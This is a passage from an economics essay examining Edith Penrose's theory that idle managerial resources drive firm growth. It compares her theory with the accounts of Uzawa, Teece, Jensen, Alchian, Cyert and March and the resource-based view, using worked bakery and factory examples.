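According to Langlois, the economists who first took up Penrose's work used it only to argue that management would limit how fast a firm grows. In Marris's model, for example, a firm grows as fast as the skills of its managerial team and its finances allow (Koutsoyiannis 1975, *Marris's Model of the Managerial Enterprise*).

Uzawa's firm grows because capacity earns more than the owner could get elsewhere. If *r* fell to 10 per cent in the example, the best growth rate would be zero, however many managers had time to spare. Penrose would have expected those managers to look for a project that was worthwhile because the firm was already paying their salaries. Uzawa's model also leaves out learning, since the curve stays the same however often the firm expands. Because he measured all of a firm's productive facilities with a single index, the model can't distinguish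 a bakery that moves into dog biscuits from one that opens a car wash.

These omissions made sense for Uzawa's purpose, which was to explain investment in a whole economy. He needed a cost he could express mathematically, and Penrose hadn't supplied one. A theory in which managers keep discovering new uses for their resources is much harder to put into an equation, because the economist would have to specify the discoveries in advance.

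The 2016 article restores part of what Uzawa left out. In its model, managers divide their time between supporting current production, training new managers and creating growth. If they spend too little time on growth, the firm misses profitable opportunities, but too much reduces current production and leaves the firm without enough managers to support its larger output later. Some training raises the best growth rate, but too much takes managers away from current work. A firm that has grown quickly will grow more slowly in the next period unless it has trained enough managers, a slowdown missing from Uzawa's model.

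Even in this model, managerial capacity increases only when managers set time aside for training. They learn nothing from running the second shop for a year, and the work never becomes routine. The article presents the model as a simple illustration of Penrose's ideas, but quotes a scholar who doubted that Penrose would have recognised her own work in Uzawa's.

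## Why expand instead of selling, leasing or shedding what is unused?

A bakery with an idle oven could start making dog biscuits, but it could also rent the oven to a caterer at night or sell it. It could let go a manager who has too little to do, and the owner could take home any spare cash. Idle capacity explains expansion only if expanding is more profitable than these alternatives, and Penrose largely left out that comparison. In a talk for the book's fiftieth anniversary, Pitelis listed "Why not sell resources" and "Why not shed resources?" among the theory's limitations.

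### What an idle hour is worth

Suppose a factory is running at full capacity. Running it takes 160 hours of managers' time a week, and the firm employs five managers for 40 hours each, leaving 40 hours unused. One more hour of managers' time would add nothing to profit, because the machines limit output. Economists call the gain from one more unit of a resource its shadow price, so the shadow price of managers' time here is zero.

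Someone now proposes a new product that another company would manufacture, so it would need managers' time but no room in the factory. After all other costs, it would earn $2 for each hour the managers spent on it. If managers cost $5 an hour, hiring one for this work would lose money. But the firm is already paying for the idle hours, so using them on the product adds $80 a week. A competitor whose managers were all busy would be right to turn the same product down.

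Then an outsider offers $3 an hour for the managers' help. Their time now has an opportunity cost (the value of its best alternative use) of $3 an hour. Leasing out the 40 hours would bring in $120, so the firm should not expand.

| Use of the 40 hours | Gain per hour | Gain per week |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them idle | $0 | $0 |
| Start the new product | $2 | $80 |
| Lease them to the outsider | $3 | $120 |
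| Dismiss one manager, if she has all the idle hours | $5 | $200 |

The last row depends on who has the spare time. If one manager has nothing to do, dismissing her saves her whole salary, but the firm may expect to need her next year, when a replacement would still be learning the job. If each of the five has eight free hours and knows a part of the business that the others don't, the firm can't remove the spare time by dismissing one of them without losing what she knows.

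More generally, let *v* be what an hour would earn in the new activity, *p* what an outsider would pay for that hour, *t* the cost of arranging and policing the deal, and *s* what the firm would save by shedding the hour. Expansion is the best choice if *v* is positive and greater than both *p − t* and *s*. In the example, if the deal cost $1.50 an hour to arrange and police, leasing would net only $60 a week. If the firm also couldn't dismiss anyone, it should start the new product after all.

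### Why idle know-how is hard to sell

The economist David Teece argued in 1982 that *t* is often high, and that firms diversify to avoid the high costs of using markets to trade the services of specialised assets (*Towards an Economic Theory of the Multiproduct Firm*, reprinted as Teece, 2003). Klein and Lien (2009), in *Diversification, Industry Structure, and Firm Strategy*, explain what this adds to Penrose. If a lorry is too big for one business, two businesses have a reason to share it, but that doesn't explain why one company should own both. If sharing contracts were cheap to write and enforce, two separate companies could make the same saving. A single company might even do worse, because of the extra bureaucracy of running two businesses.

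The bakery can rent out a lorry fairly easily, but selling a hotel what its bakers know about slow baking is harder. The hotel can't tell what the knowledge is worth until it has seen it, and by then it may not need to pay. Much of the knowledge isn't written down, so a baker would have to go and show the hotel's staff. If the skill lies in how four bakers work together, the hotel would have to borrow all four.

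Some unused services can't be offered for sale. Augier and Teece (2007), in *Dynamic Capabilities and Multinational Enterprise*, quote Penrose's remark that unused services may exist "in the concealed form of unused abilities". If nobody at the bakery has noticed an ability, the bakery can't offer it to the hotel.

Wernerfelt (2021), in *Diversified firms*, adds a reason why a firm may find it hard to rent out part of a team's time. A company that sells one luxury brand would like its own designers, who specialise in both digital advertising and luxury goods, but can't keep them busy all week. It could lend them to other luxury companies on their free days, but would have to negotiate each loan. If it buys a second luxury brand, its existing employment contracts cover the designers' work on both. Wernerfelt assumes that one contract covering many possible tasks costs less than a separate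 contract for each. On that assumption, a team's time can be indivisible in practice even though it is easy to divide by the hour.

Teece's argument explains much of why a firm would expand instead of selling or leasing its unused know-how and teams. Penrose had already given part of the explanation, because managers whose experience is specific to one firm are worth less to outsiders, which lowers *p*. But Teece's argument explains much less about ovens, warehouses and lorries, which have ordinary rental markets. A firm that expands just to fill a warehouse needs another reason not to rent out the space.

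Even when know-how is hard to sell, managers may not see that they should use it elsewhere. *Resource redeployment* (2026) points out that outside markets price generic capital and labour well, but treats it as an open question how clearly managers see the case for moving their firm's own capabilities. Without an outside offer to prompt them, they may leave a capability unused.

Using spare resources inside the firm has costs too. *Diversification, Coordination Costs, and Organizational Rigidity* (2010), a study of American taxi and limousine firms, attributes a 16 per cent fall in paid ride-miles per taxi to organisational rigidity in established firms that diversified. A firm has to subtract such losses from *v* before comparing it with an outsider's offer.

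### Cooperating with another firm

Ten years before Teece's article, George Richardson's *The Organisation of Industry* (1972) described another way to use know-how that is hard to sell. Firms can also coordinate by cooperating, which Richardson defined as accepting some obligation about how they will behave in future. He rejected the picture of firms as islands of planning in a sea of market transactions.

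Richardson's main example was the British retailer Marks and Spencer. It designed clothes, chose the cloth and even specified the needles its suppliers were to use. It also helped millers develop flour for its cakes and decided how many cherries and walnuts went into them. It did this without owning shares in its suppliers or signing long-term contracts with them. A blanket maker that had committed much of its capacity to Marks and Spencer was open to exploitation, but Richardson thought the retailer had too much to lose from a reputation for treating suppliers unfairly.

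Richardson applied the same reasoning to technology. If a company sells a licence for a fixed sum and remains free to make the product itself, it and the buyer may compete until neither covers its costs. The buyer will therefore want some assurance about what the seller will do next. It will usually also need drawings, tools and continuing help from the seller's engineers, so the sale turns into cooperation. This could suit a company with idle engineers, because they would have paid work and the company would not have to build a factory or learn to sell a new product.

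To show that a firm should expand, Teece therefore has to show that expanding is better than a lasting partnership, not only that selling know-how in a single transaction costs a lot. Richardson expected most firms, most of the time, to do best by expanding into activities that suit their own capabilities, and he credited Penrose with explaining how they do so. He thought cooperation was more useful when a project also required skills the firm lacked, as when the chemical company ICI worked with the textile maker Courtaulds on spinning nylon.

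### When the managers are already busy

In the factory example, the 40 hours were free because nobody was using them. Levinthal and Wu (2010), in *Opportunity Costs and Non-Scale Free Capabilities*, regard this as a limiting case. A brand or a computer program can serve a second business without being withdrawn from the first, but engineers and managers can't. They are usually busy already, so a firm has to take them off existing work to use them in a new activity.

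To illustrate their model, suppose a firm has 100 customers who each buy one unit at $5. When its engineers spend all their time on this market, each unit costs $1 and the firm makes a profit of $400. The unit cost doubles to $2 if they spend only half their time on it.

Now a second market opens, also with 100 customers paying $5. If the firm divides the engineers equally, each unit costs $2 in both markets and total profit rises to $600. Entering the second market is the right decision, even though the profit margin falls from 80 to 60 per cent.

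If the second market has only 16 customers, the firm should stay out. If it entered, its best choice would be to give the new market two-sevenths of the engineers' time, which would earn $24 there but reduce profit in the old market by $40. With these numbers, the new market needs more than 25 customers to be worth entering. A brand that kept costs at $1 in both markets would make even the 16 customers worth serving, because doing so would take nothing away from the other 100.

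Levinthal and Wu cite evidence that a company's existing business suffers when it expands using people who are already busy. One study found that when a company diversified by buying a plant, the new plant became more productive but the company's existing plants became less so. Another found that entering a new drug market reduced pharmaceutical companies' performance in their existing markets.

Levinthal and Wu's argument changes what "unused" means. An engineering team can be fully occupied and still be worth moving if its present market has stopped growing and another offers more. They quote Chandler on DuPont and General Electric, which had "accumulated vast resources" and needed new markets when their old ones stopped growing in the late 1920s and the 1930s. This argument is more general than Penrose's, but weaker. If useful work in the old business soon takes up the time that learning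 frees, a firm has no reason to move anyone until it has a better opportunity elsewhere.

### Managers who would rather not give the money back

The explanations so far assume that a firm seeks the most profitable use of its resources. The American economist Michael Jensen thought managers often had other aims. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), he defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project that is worth more than it costs, allowing for what investors could earn elsewhere. The company has no profitable use for this cash, so it should go to the shareholders. But paying it out leaves managers with less under their control, whereas growth gives them more power, tends to raise their pay and creates jobs into which they can promote their subordinates.

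Teece's argument works least well for cash, because a company can pay a dividend without finding a buyer for its know-how. Cash that shareholders could take out always has an opportunity cost to them, even if the company would otherwise leave it in the bank. If they can earn 10 per cent elsewhere and a new business would earn 7 per cent, every $100 the company puts into that business costs them $3 a year.

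Jensen's main evidence came from American oil companies. The price of crude rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, but people then used less oil, which left the industry with more capacity than it needed. The ten largest oil companies had a cash flow of $48.5 billion in 1984, and they kept spending heavily on exploration. Jensen cites estimates that each dollar spent on finding and recovering oil in 1982–84 produced at most 90 cents of value, and possibly less than 60.

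Mobil also bought a retailer, Exxon bought makers of electrical and office equipment, and several other oil companies bought mining companies. Jensen counted these purchases among the least successful of the decade. He blamed bad luck in part, since the minerals industry collapsed, but also the managers' lack of experience outside oil. On Penrose's theory, that inexperience should have counted against such purchases, because the oil companies had few unused abilities that would help them run a department store. Unused money seems to explain the purchases much better than unused expertise does.

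Jensen proposed debt as the remedy. When a company borrows money, gives it to its shareholders and has to repay the lenders out of future earnings, its managers have less to spend. This does harm if the managers would have used the cash well, and Jensen accepted that debt was less useful for growing companies with many profitable projects.

### What would tell these accounts apart?

When a company with spare resources enters a new business, a researcher can't tell from that alone why it did so. A fall in its profit margin doesn't settle the question either, because both Jensen and Levinthal and Wu would expect one. In Levinthal and Wu's example, the firm's margin fell from 80 to 60 per cent while its owners became richer.

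Stock-market values have the same problem. Klein and Lien review studies which found that American companies that operated in several industries were worth less, relative to their assets, than specialised ones in the 1980s and early 1990s. Later researchers pointed out that companies already in difficulty are more likely to diversify. Correcting for this made the gap much smaller, and in some estimates reversed it. A similar gap appears between companies with many units and simpler ones in the same industry, so complexity may explain some of the gap attributed to diversification.

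A better test is whether the expansion earned more than the same money would have earned for shareholders elsewhere, after counting any losses in the old business. If it did, Jensen's explanation is unnecessary. Share prices on the day of an announcement give a rough idea of what investors expect. Jensen cites a study in which share prices fell when oil companies announced more spending on exploration between 1975 and 1981, but rose when industrial companies announced more investment. This supports Jensen on oil but suggests that investors didn't see growth in general as waste.

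Spare cash, unlike spare engineers, can fund expansion into any business, so one could also study what companies do after a windfall that leaves their business prospects unchanged. If they spend it on unrelated acquisitions that lose money, Jensen's account fits best. To test Teece's account, one could check whether companies expand less when a resource they own becomes easier to rent out or license. Neither test would show that one account is right about every company, because the same managers may have both idle engineers and too much cash.

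### Did Amazon rent out its spare servers?

A popular story about Amazon would make a neat example of leasing. In the story, Amazon bought enough servers for the Christmas rush, found that most sat idle the rest of the year, and started renting them out. This became Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business.

People who were there reject the story. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, called it "a myth" in January 2011, in remarks reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's website. He said that AWS would have used up the spare capacity of Amazon's retail business within two months of launch, and that Amazon had always considered AWS a business in its own right. Benjamin Black, who is widely credited with co-writing the first proposal for AWS, told CIO in *The myth about how Amazon's Web service started just won't die* that the story was "totally false" and that Amazon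 had built every part of AWS for the purpose.

The story is also impractical. Amazon's shop had spare servers in spring but needed them in December, when the opportunity cost of renting them out would have been very high. Few companies would have run their websites on machines that Amazon might take back before Christmas.

The rest of the history is less settled. GeekWire's *AWS at 20* reports several competing accounts of how the business began, some from former employees who think Amazon has simplified the story to center on its current leaders. Andy Jassy, who ran AWS and later all of Amazon, disputed the journalist Brad Stone's version in a one-star review of Stone's book. Amazon's engineers had presumably learned a lot from running a very large website, and that knowledge might have been the unused resource behind AWS. Vogels and Black were denying a claim about spare machines, so their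 remarks don't settle whether it was.

Even if the popular story were true, it would explain very little of AWS's growth. Idle servers could have given Amazon a reason to find AWS's first customers, but once those servers were full, Amazon would have needed another reason to buy more.

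## Does the theory need a firm that wants to grow?

Penrose's theory needs people who want something they can get by using idle capacity, but they don't have to want a larger firm. In her account, they usually want profit. A manager with a free day who sees that another shop would be profitable has a reason to open it, even if she would be just as happy with a small company that earned the same money.

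Penrose made growth depend on human motivation, usually "the businessman's search for profits", though she sometimes wrote as if firms grew of their own accord. Both ideas appear in one sentence of a 1955 article, from which Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, quotes her claim that "a predisposition to grow is inherent in the very nature of firms". On this view, firms tend to grow because they keep having unused services and the people who run them keep looking for profit. If nobody were looking for profit, the services would stay unused.

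### Profit, kept in the firm

The managers in Penrose's book pursue long-run profit as far as they can judge it, but she didn't suppose that they could work out the single most profitable course. Pitelis (2007), in *A Note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)*, calls this a "watered down" profit motive. Penrose also accepted that managers might be motivated by power or "the mere love of the game", but she thought they would usually need profits to pursue these too.

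Penrose thought that managers wanted profits "for the sake of the firm itself", so that they could reinvest them and make more. Seeking profit and seeking growth therefore lead to almost the same investments. If a bakery keeps everything it earns, the most profitable new shop this year also provides the most money for new shops next year. A manager who cares about profit and one who cares about long-run growth will choose the same site. Both will reject a shop that would always lose money, because it would leave less to invest later.

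Seeking profit and seeking growth lead to different choices when the owner could earn more by taking the money out of the firm. Penrose's managers would rather keep it in, so her theory does include some preference for growth. But that preference affects what managers do with a profit once they have it, and an owner who planned to take all of it out would still have a reason to fill an idle oven.

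Some owners wouldn't bother to look for ways to grow. Penrose defined enterprise as a psychological disposition to take a chance in the hope of gain. Connell explains that, on Penrose's account, the enterprising decision to look for opportunities has to come before any economic decision about whether a particular one would pay. The owner of a bakery who makes a comfortable living and goes fishing on her free afternoons may never work out whether expanding would pay.

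Pitelis reports that Penrose called unused services "an incentive to expand", but only for "the enterprising firm". Unused services therefore don't lead every firm to grow. Penrose mostly avoided this difficulty by writing about firms that do grow successfully, so she didn't need to estimate how many owners would rather not expand.

### Do firms grow as organisms do?

Penrose had argued for the importance of human decisions in a 1952 article, *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm*, which criticised three comparisons between firms and living things. The economist Kenneth Boulding had proposed that firms have a life cycle, and that they keep their finances in balance much as a body keeps its temperature steady. Another economist, Armen Alchian, had compared competition among firms to natural selection.

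Penrose didn't object to using a comparison to brighten up a dull explanation. But she argued that a comparison can explain a process only if there is reason to believe that the two processes have enough in common. Unlike a tree's growth, a firm's growth involves decisions. Saying that a bakery opened a second shop because it had reached that stage of its life leaves out the manager who had time to spare and noticed an empty building near the station. Penrose called it "downright obscurantism" to treat a firm's growth as the unfolding of its genetic nature.

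She also worried about the political use of such comparisons. If people think of a firm's growth as natural, they may see it as inevitable and stop asking whether it is good for anyone outside the firm. Levallois points to a footnote in which Penrose cited the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, who called the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest" and compared it to growing a splendid rose by sacrificing the buds around it. The risk of political misuse is a good reason to be careful with the comparison, but it doesn't show that selection has no effect on firms.

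### Can selection replace the motive?

Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), proposed that economists could do without the assumption that firms maximise profit. An owner can't know in advance which option will make the most profit, because each has a range of possible results, so telling her to maximise profit doesn't help her much. But firms that make money survive and those that lose it eventually close, whatever their owners intended.

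Suppose the price of flour doubles. Some bakeries habitually waste a lot of flour and others very little. The wasteful ones go out of business, so the average bakery uses less flour per loaf. An economist who assumed that bakers maximise profit would have predicted this, although no baker changed anything. Athenarium's *Uncertainty and the guide to action* quotes Alchian's conclusion that motivation and foresight, "while sufficient, are not necessary", though he didn't claim that business people lack them.

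The same reasoning applies to growth. Imagine 100 bakeries with one shop each. Ten owners habitually open another shop whenever they have the time, and their businesses grow by 10 per cent a year. The other ninety never expand. After 25 years, the ten would have about 108 shops between them and the ninety would still have 90. Most shops would then belong to firms that expand when they have spare capacity, even if their owners had no wish to be large and had just picked up the habit from their parents.

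According to *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing* (Garcia Gojon, 2023), Penrose first objected that a biological analogy was out of place in economics. She added that an economist who knew which firms would survive would also know how to make a profit. Alchian replied in 1953 that his argument didn't depend on the analogy, and that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a particular business. He seems to have been right on the second point, since an economist who can't run a bakery can still predict that wasteful bakeries will close.

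Penrose's rejoinder, also from 1953, was stronger. Selection removes inefficient firms only if competition is intense, and she argued that Alchian had no grounds to assume this of firms that act at random. Animals compete because they have more offspring than the food supply can support, but firms don't reproduce. If a town's bakeries are wasteful, they will stay in business until somebody opens a better one, and people usually do that because they hope to make money. Alchian could leave the profit motive out of his account of existing firms, but he seems to have needed it to explain why new competitors appear.

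Garcia Gojon illustrates the problem with a small model. Two firms each choose at random to make one or both of two products, using one or both of two inputs. That gives 81 possible pairs of choices, and both firms earn the maximum profit in only nine of them. When a firm makes a loss, it closes and a new firm takes its place and chooses at random. Surviving firms repeat their previous choices. In the long run, both firms earn the maximum in only 16 per cent of cases. They earn a smaller profit in 52 per cent and just break even in the other 32 per cent.

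These percentages depend on the model's rule that once both firms are breaking even, no third firm can enter with a better combination and drive them out. The model therefore shows how badly selection works when there is little competition, which was Penrose's point, but it doesn't show that selection would also fail in a crowded market.

In his 1964 dissertation, the economist Sidney Winter found another gap in Alchian's argument, which didn't distinguish between a firm's actions and the rules it follows. A bakery might open a shop in the right place by luck, survive, and then choose the next site just as blindly. Selection can make successful behaviour more common only if firms keep behaving the same way. The ten growing bakeries in the example meet this condition because their owners have a lasting habit. Winter also doubted that selection would work fast enough to eliminate every firm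 that failed to maximise its profit.

Alchian and Penrose were partly answering different questions. Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, compared the standard theory of the firm to a theory of how drivers overtake. We can predict that traffic will slow in fog, but not that a particular driver will slow down, and on a nearly empty road even the prediction about traffic may fail. Similarly, selection might explain why firms that use their spare capacity are common in an industry with many competitors. Penrose wanted to explain the choices of individual companies, such as Hercules's move from explosives into lacquers, so she needed to know what their managers saw and wanted.

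Penrose later became friendlier to evolutionary ideas. In the 1990s, she praised the growth of evolutionary thinking in economics, and Levallois reports that she told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson she had revised her opinion. But she still included the firm's motive in her account of growth. *Knowledge Creation in the Learning Firm* quotes her 1995 foreword, in which she called growth an evolutionary process "in the context of the purposive firm".

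### The same forty hours under three motives

Economists who agreed with Penrose that firms have purposes disagreed about what those purposes were. To compare them, suppose the factory whose managers have 40 idle hours a week can neither dismiss any of them nor lease out their time. The new product would use up those hours and add $80 a week to profit. A second product would also earn $80 a week before management costs, but the firm would have to hire another manager for 40 hours at $5 an hour, so it would lose $120 a week on that product.

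A firm that seeks profit will start the first product and turn down the second. It uses the idle time it has but has no reason to acquire more. Its managers care about the long run, so they might still hire someone at a loss if they expected her to earn more than she cost in later years. Otherwise they will wait. If after a year they have learned to run the first product in half the time, they will have 20 idle hours again and can look for another use for them. On Penrose's theory, the firm grows step by step in this way, even though nobody in it set out to make it large.

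Some economists in the late 1950s and 1960s thought that salaried managers wanted their companies to be large. The American economist William Baumol proposed in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959) that managers try to sell as much as they can while making enough profit to satisfy shareholders and pay for expansion. He later proposed that they try to increase sales as fast as they can instead. In Marris's theory, managers want growth for much the same reasons that Jensen later gave, such as pay and power, but they also want to keep their jobs. If they expand so fast that the shares become cheap compared with the company's assets, someone may buy the company and replace them.

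Managers like these would start both products if the rest of the business earned enough to cover the loss on the second. In the earlier example from Uzawa's model, the firm was worth most to its owner if it grew at 5 per cent a year. Managers who wanted growth would choose 8 per cent instead, provided that the firm's lower value was still high enough to deter a takeover.

If a firm aims to grow, idle capacity explains less of its growth. The managers in Marris's theory would want to expand even if they were fully occupied, and they would hire people to do it. Having 40 idle hours makes their next expansion cheaper, but they would have looked for one anyway. For a firm that seeks profit, the idle hours make the first product worth starting.

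Salaried managers may not care more about growth than owners do. Machlup suggested that a wealthy owner may let considerations other than profit affect her decisions, while a professional manager may identify with the business and pursue profit more single-mindedly. Or, he suggested, managers may have other goals but be so much better trained that they still make more profit than the owner would. He also noted that the leading supporters of the managerial theories went back to assuming profit maximisation where competition was strong, because managers there had little freedom to do anything else. Marris thought that Penrose had given no account of the motives for growth that economists could use.

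In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March instead saw a firm as a coalition of groups that bargain over goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. No group knows enough to find the best plan, so they set targets and try to meet them. They look for a better plan mainly when they have missed a target.

If the factory has met its profit target, nobody needs to find a use for the managers' 40 spare hours. The managers might hold longer meetings, go home early, or write an extra report for the sales department, which has been complaining that production gets all the attention. Cyert and March used the term "organizational slack" for the resources a firm has beyond what it needs to hold its coalition of groups together. A firm with plenty of slack can give each group some of what it wants without deciding which is right.

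But suppose profit falls $50 a week short of the target. The managers then search, find the first product and launch it. The extra $80 takes them past the target, so they stop looking. They had the same idle hours a month earlier but did nothing with them.

| What managers want | First product (uses idle hours, adds $80) | Second product (needs a new manager, loses $120) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit | Start it | Wait until more hours are free |
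| Growth | Start it | Start it, if total profit stays high enough |
| Enough profit, target already met | Ignore it, unless some group wants it | Ignore it |
| Enough profit, $50 below target | Start it, then stop looking | Ignore it |

The exception in the third row comes from a problem that Cyert and March found in their own theory. If firms search when they are in trouble, less successful firms should innovate more, but the evidence Cyert and March had didn't support this. They therefore added that slack can pay for projects that a group inside the firm strongly favours but that the firm would not approve if money were short. Pitelis argues that this explains how a successful firm can afford to innovate but gives no general reason why it would. The group might, for example, prefer to spend the slack on nicer offices. In Penrose's theory, managers have a reason to innovate because they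 expect to profit from using the resources they already have.

Pitelis also thinks that Penrose could have learned from Cyert and March, since she left conflict within firms almost entirely out of her theory. He suggests that managers will tend to use slack to contain conflict when groups see their interests as irreconcilable and the firm faces little outside competition. They are more likely to use it for innovation when people share an overall aim and competition is intense. This is plausible, and it would explain why two firms with the same idle hours might use them differently. But he acknowledges that conflict, excess resources and productive opportunity are all hard to measure.

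Firms that aim for good enough results may still grow if their standard for good enough keeps rising. Cyert and March thought that firms adjust their targets over time. If the factory's managers set each year's minimum profit a little above the previous year's profit, they will soon have to find a use for any idle hours. After several years, an outsider might be unable to tell them from managers trying to maximize profit.

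### When idle capacity leads to expansion

Idle capacity can lead a firm to expand only if somebody has an aim that using it would serve. That aim could be profit or many other things. A charity that wants to teach as many adults as possible to read has a reason to add a class if one of its teachers has a free evening, even if its staff don't care how big the charity is.

Somebody must also see how the spare resource could be used. The charity's director may know that the teacher is free on Thursdays but not that night-shift workers at a nearby warehouse would come to an afternoon class. Cyert and March's theory suggests that whether people notice such a use depends partly on whether they are looking for one, and that they look harder when something has gone wrong.

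The opportunity cost of putting managers' spare time to a new use has to be low compared with what that use would bring, and it includes the value managers put on their time. Pitelis objects that Penrose overlooked this cost when she treated unused services as almost free. The firm pays a manager the same salary whether or not she fills her spare hours, but filling them may mean giving up relaxed afternoons she enjoys. If she gets nothing in return, she may not tell the firm she has hours to spare.

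Finally, the person who sees the use must have the authority to act on it, or be able to persuade someone who has it. The driver who noticed that the cafés ran out of bread at noon couldn't start a midday round by himself. If the bakery's owner had told everyone to stick to the morning deliveries, the van would have stayed idle no matter how profitable the round would have been.

A growth goal isn't one of these conditions. The first condition calls for an aim, and growth could meet it, but so could profit or literacy. Selection can make firms with certain habits more common, but people in each firm still have to act, so the theory still needs an aim, at least to explain what a particular firm did.

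A firm will keep expanding only if its aim is open-ended. A baker who wants to supply her village with bread may buy a van and use it more and more until everyone has enough. After that, she has no reason to drive to the next village, even if the van sits idle all afternoon. A baker who wants more profit has a reason to go there if it pays, and then to keep looking for other opportunities. But she has a reason to buy a second van only if she expects it to earn more than it costs, while a baker who wants the largest bakery in the county might buy it anyway.

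## What did the resource-based view keep from Penrose, and what did it drop?

Business strategy scholars took up Penrose's book in the 1980s, more than twenty years after it appeared, and developed what became known as the resource-based view. They kept her idea that each firm is a distinct collection of resources, but most of them used it to explain why some firms stay more profitable than their competitors, whereas Penrose had used it to explain why firms grow. Unused services, which are central to her explanation, play little part in theirs.

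### From products to resources

Economists had studied how firms keep competitors out of their markets so that governments could stop them. In 1980, the economist Michael Porter turned this antitrust research into advice for managers on how to keep competitors out. But as Langlois recounts, American manufacturers were by then losing customers to Japanese companies that made good products at low cost but didn't seem to be better strategists.

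In *A Resource-based View of the Firm*, Wernerfelt (1984) proposed analysing a company by its resources instead of its products. He credited Penrose with the idea of a firm as a broad set of resources, and thought economists had neglected it because resources such as technological skill don't suit their mathematics. Teece told Langlois that Wernerfelt had come across her book through one of Teece's citations.

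One of Wernerfelt's examples is BIC, which used its skill in mass marketing to sell products as different as pens, lighters and razors. BIC also tried selling tights, but that skill wasn't enough.

BIC entered its markets one after another, and Wernerfelt used a small model to show why that can be the best course. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a bakery sells slow-baked bread in its town and could also supply hotels. The hotel business would bring in $90,000 a year after ingredients, but would cost $100,000 to run this year. Bakers learn with practice, so each hour of slow baking this year cuts next year's costs by $2 in each business. If the town's customers keep them baking for 10,000 hours, the hotel business will cost only $80,000 next year and make a profit of $10,000. The bakery should wait until then, because starting now would lose $10,000 and add perhaps 1,000 hours of practice,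 which would save only $4,000 next year across the two businesses.

As in Penrose's theory, what a firm learns in one activity helps it expand into another. But in this model, nobody needs to have time to spare. The bakery moves into hotels because practice has lowered its costs, even if its bakers are busy in both years. Wernerfelt cited Penrose in describing a firm's best growth as a balance between using the resources it has and developing new ones. On this view, a firm may deliberately build a resource to use later. He mentioned a report that Japanese companies had gone into computer chips to gain skills they would need to make computers.

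Wernerfelt also argued that a resource would "lead to high returns over longer periods of time" when one company's having it made it more expensive, or less rewarding, for others to acquire. Customer loyalty is an example, because winning over loyal customers costs a newcomer more than it cost the company that got there first. He compared a technological lead to a tall tree in a low forest, which gets more sun and so stays taller. Later work in the resource-based view developed this part of his article much further than the part about growth.

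### Resources that competitors can't copy

Barney (1991), in *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage*, assumed that companies hold different resources and that these differences last. He argued that a resource can give a company a lasting advantage only if it is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to replace with something else.

An ordinary oven is valuable to a bakery but not rare, since any competitor can buy one. A popular new recipe is rare until other bakers taste the bread and work out how to make it. The teamwork of four people who have baked together for years may be valuable, rare and hard to imitate. Even so, it won't protect the bakery's advantage if a machine can make bread that customers like just as much.

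This test doesn't depend on whether the resource is fully used. An oven that is idle every afternoon gives the manager a reason to look for something else to bake, but it doesn't give the bakery a lasting advantage. The four bakers may provide that advantage even when their order book is full, but then they don't give the manager Penrose's reason to expand. The bakery could earn unusually high profits from them for decades without growing.

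*Development of the resource-based view of the firm* (2009) cites Barney's work as an example of treating resources as a stock of assets that a firm can draw on over a limited life. In Penrose's theory, resources are less like a stock, because people find new services in them as they work. Her distinction between resources and services is therefore much less important to Barney's theory than to her own.

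*The Future of Resource Based Theory* (2011), a review that Barney co-wrote, credits Penrose with the idea that a firm's growth is limited when it has too few resources. This describes the managerial limit fairly but leaves out her claim that spare resources encourage a firm to grow.

### Did Penrose found the school?

Strategy scholars came to cite Penrose as a founder of the resource-based view. *The Resource-Based View Within the Conversation of Strategic Management*, for example, names her book and Wernerfelt's article as sources of the approach. In 2002, Alan Rugman and Alain Verbeke argued that calling her a founder was a misunderstanding. They thought she had said little about how growth affects profits, and that her work had little bearing on how a firm protects a competitive advantage.

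A rent is what a resource earns beyond the amount needed to keep it in its present use. Rugman and Verbeke (2004), in *A Final Word on Edith Penrose*, argued that Penrose didn't think rents were worth pursuing and wanted innovation by firms to make society better off. Her doctoral thesis gives this reading some support. According to Langlois, she argued in it that international agreements should require patent holders to license their inventions, especially in less-developed countries. Such a rule would weaken patents, which are one of the surest ways to stop competitors from copying a product.

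Foss (1999) had already made a more theoretical objection in *Edith Penrose, economics and strategic management*. Strategy scholars asked whether a firm could keep earning rents in equilibrium, a state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing, whereas Penrose studied firms that never reach it. In a 2002 chapter quoted by Langlois, Foss added that resource-based scholars forget that revenue comes from "the actual application in production, and not the mere possession, of resources".

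Foss (1997), in *Equilibrium vs Evolution in the Resource-Based Perspective*, argued that the resource-based school didn't understand how firms create resources, and so tended to look backwards. This is a serious problem for a theory that is supposed to guide managers, because it is much easier to find a rare and valuable resource in a company that has already succeeded than to tell a manager which resource to start building.

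Kor and Mahoney answered Rugman and Verbeke with passages from Penrose's book. She wrote that a firm enters an occupied market because it believes "it has some competitive advantage" that will make the investment profitable. She listed protections for established firms, including brand loyalty, reputation, good arrangements with distributors and the large amount of capital a newcomer would need. She also said that a new activity succeeds only if it uses the firm's resources better than any alternative would. These passages show that she cared about profit and knew that some market positions are hard for competitors to challenge.

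They also found five things in her theory that would keep competitors from copying a firm: its history of building up resources, what its managers know about the firm, their experience of working together, their entrepreneurial vision, and the firm's particular capacity to learn and diversify. Much of this is the managerial limit applied to competitors. A competitor can't hire someone with the bakery manager's experience any faster than the bakery can, unless it lures her away, and even then it won't get the colleagues she knows how to work with. Penrose used this limit mainly to explain how fast a firm can grow, but it explains just as well why competitors can't catch up quickly.

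Kor and Mahoney's most direct evidence is that Penrose called unused services "a source of competitive advantage" as well as an incentive to expand. But she may have meant one of her economies of growth, an advantage that a firm can get from having unused services and that can disappear once the new business needs equipment of its own. Barney wanted to explain the advantage a firm gets from resources that nobody else has.

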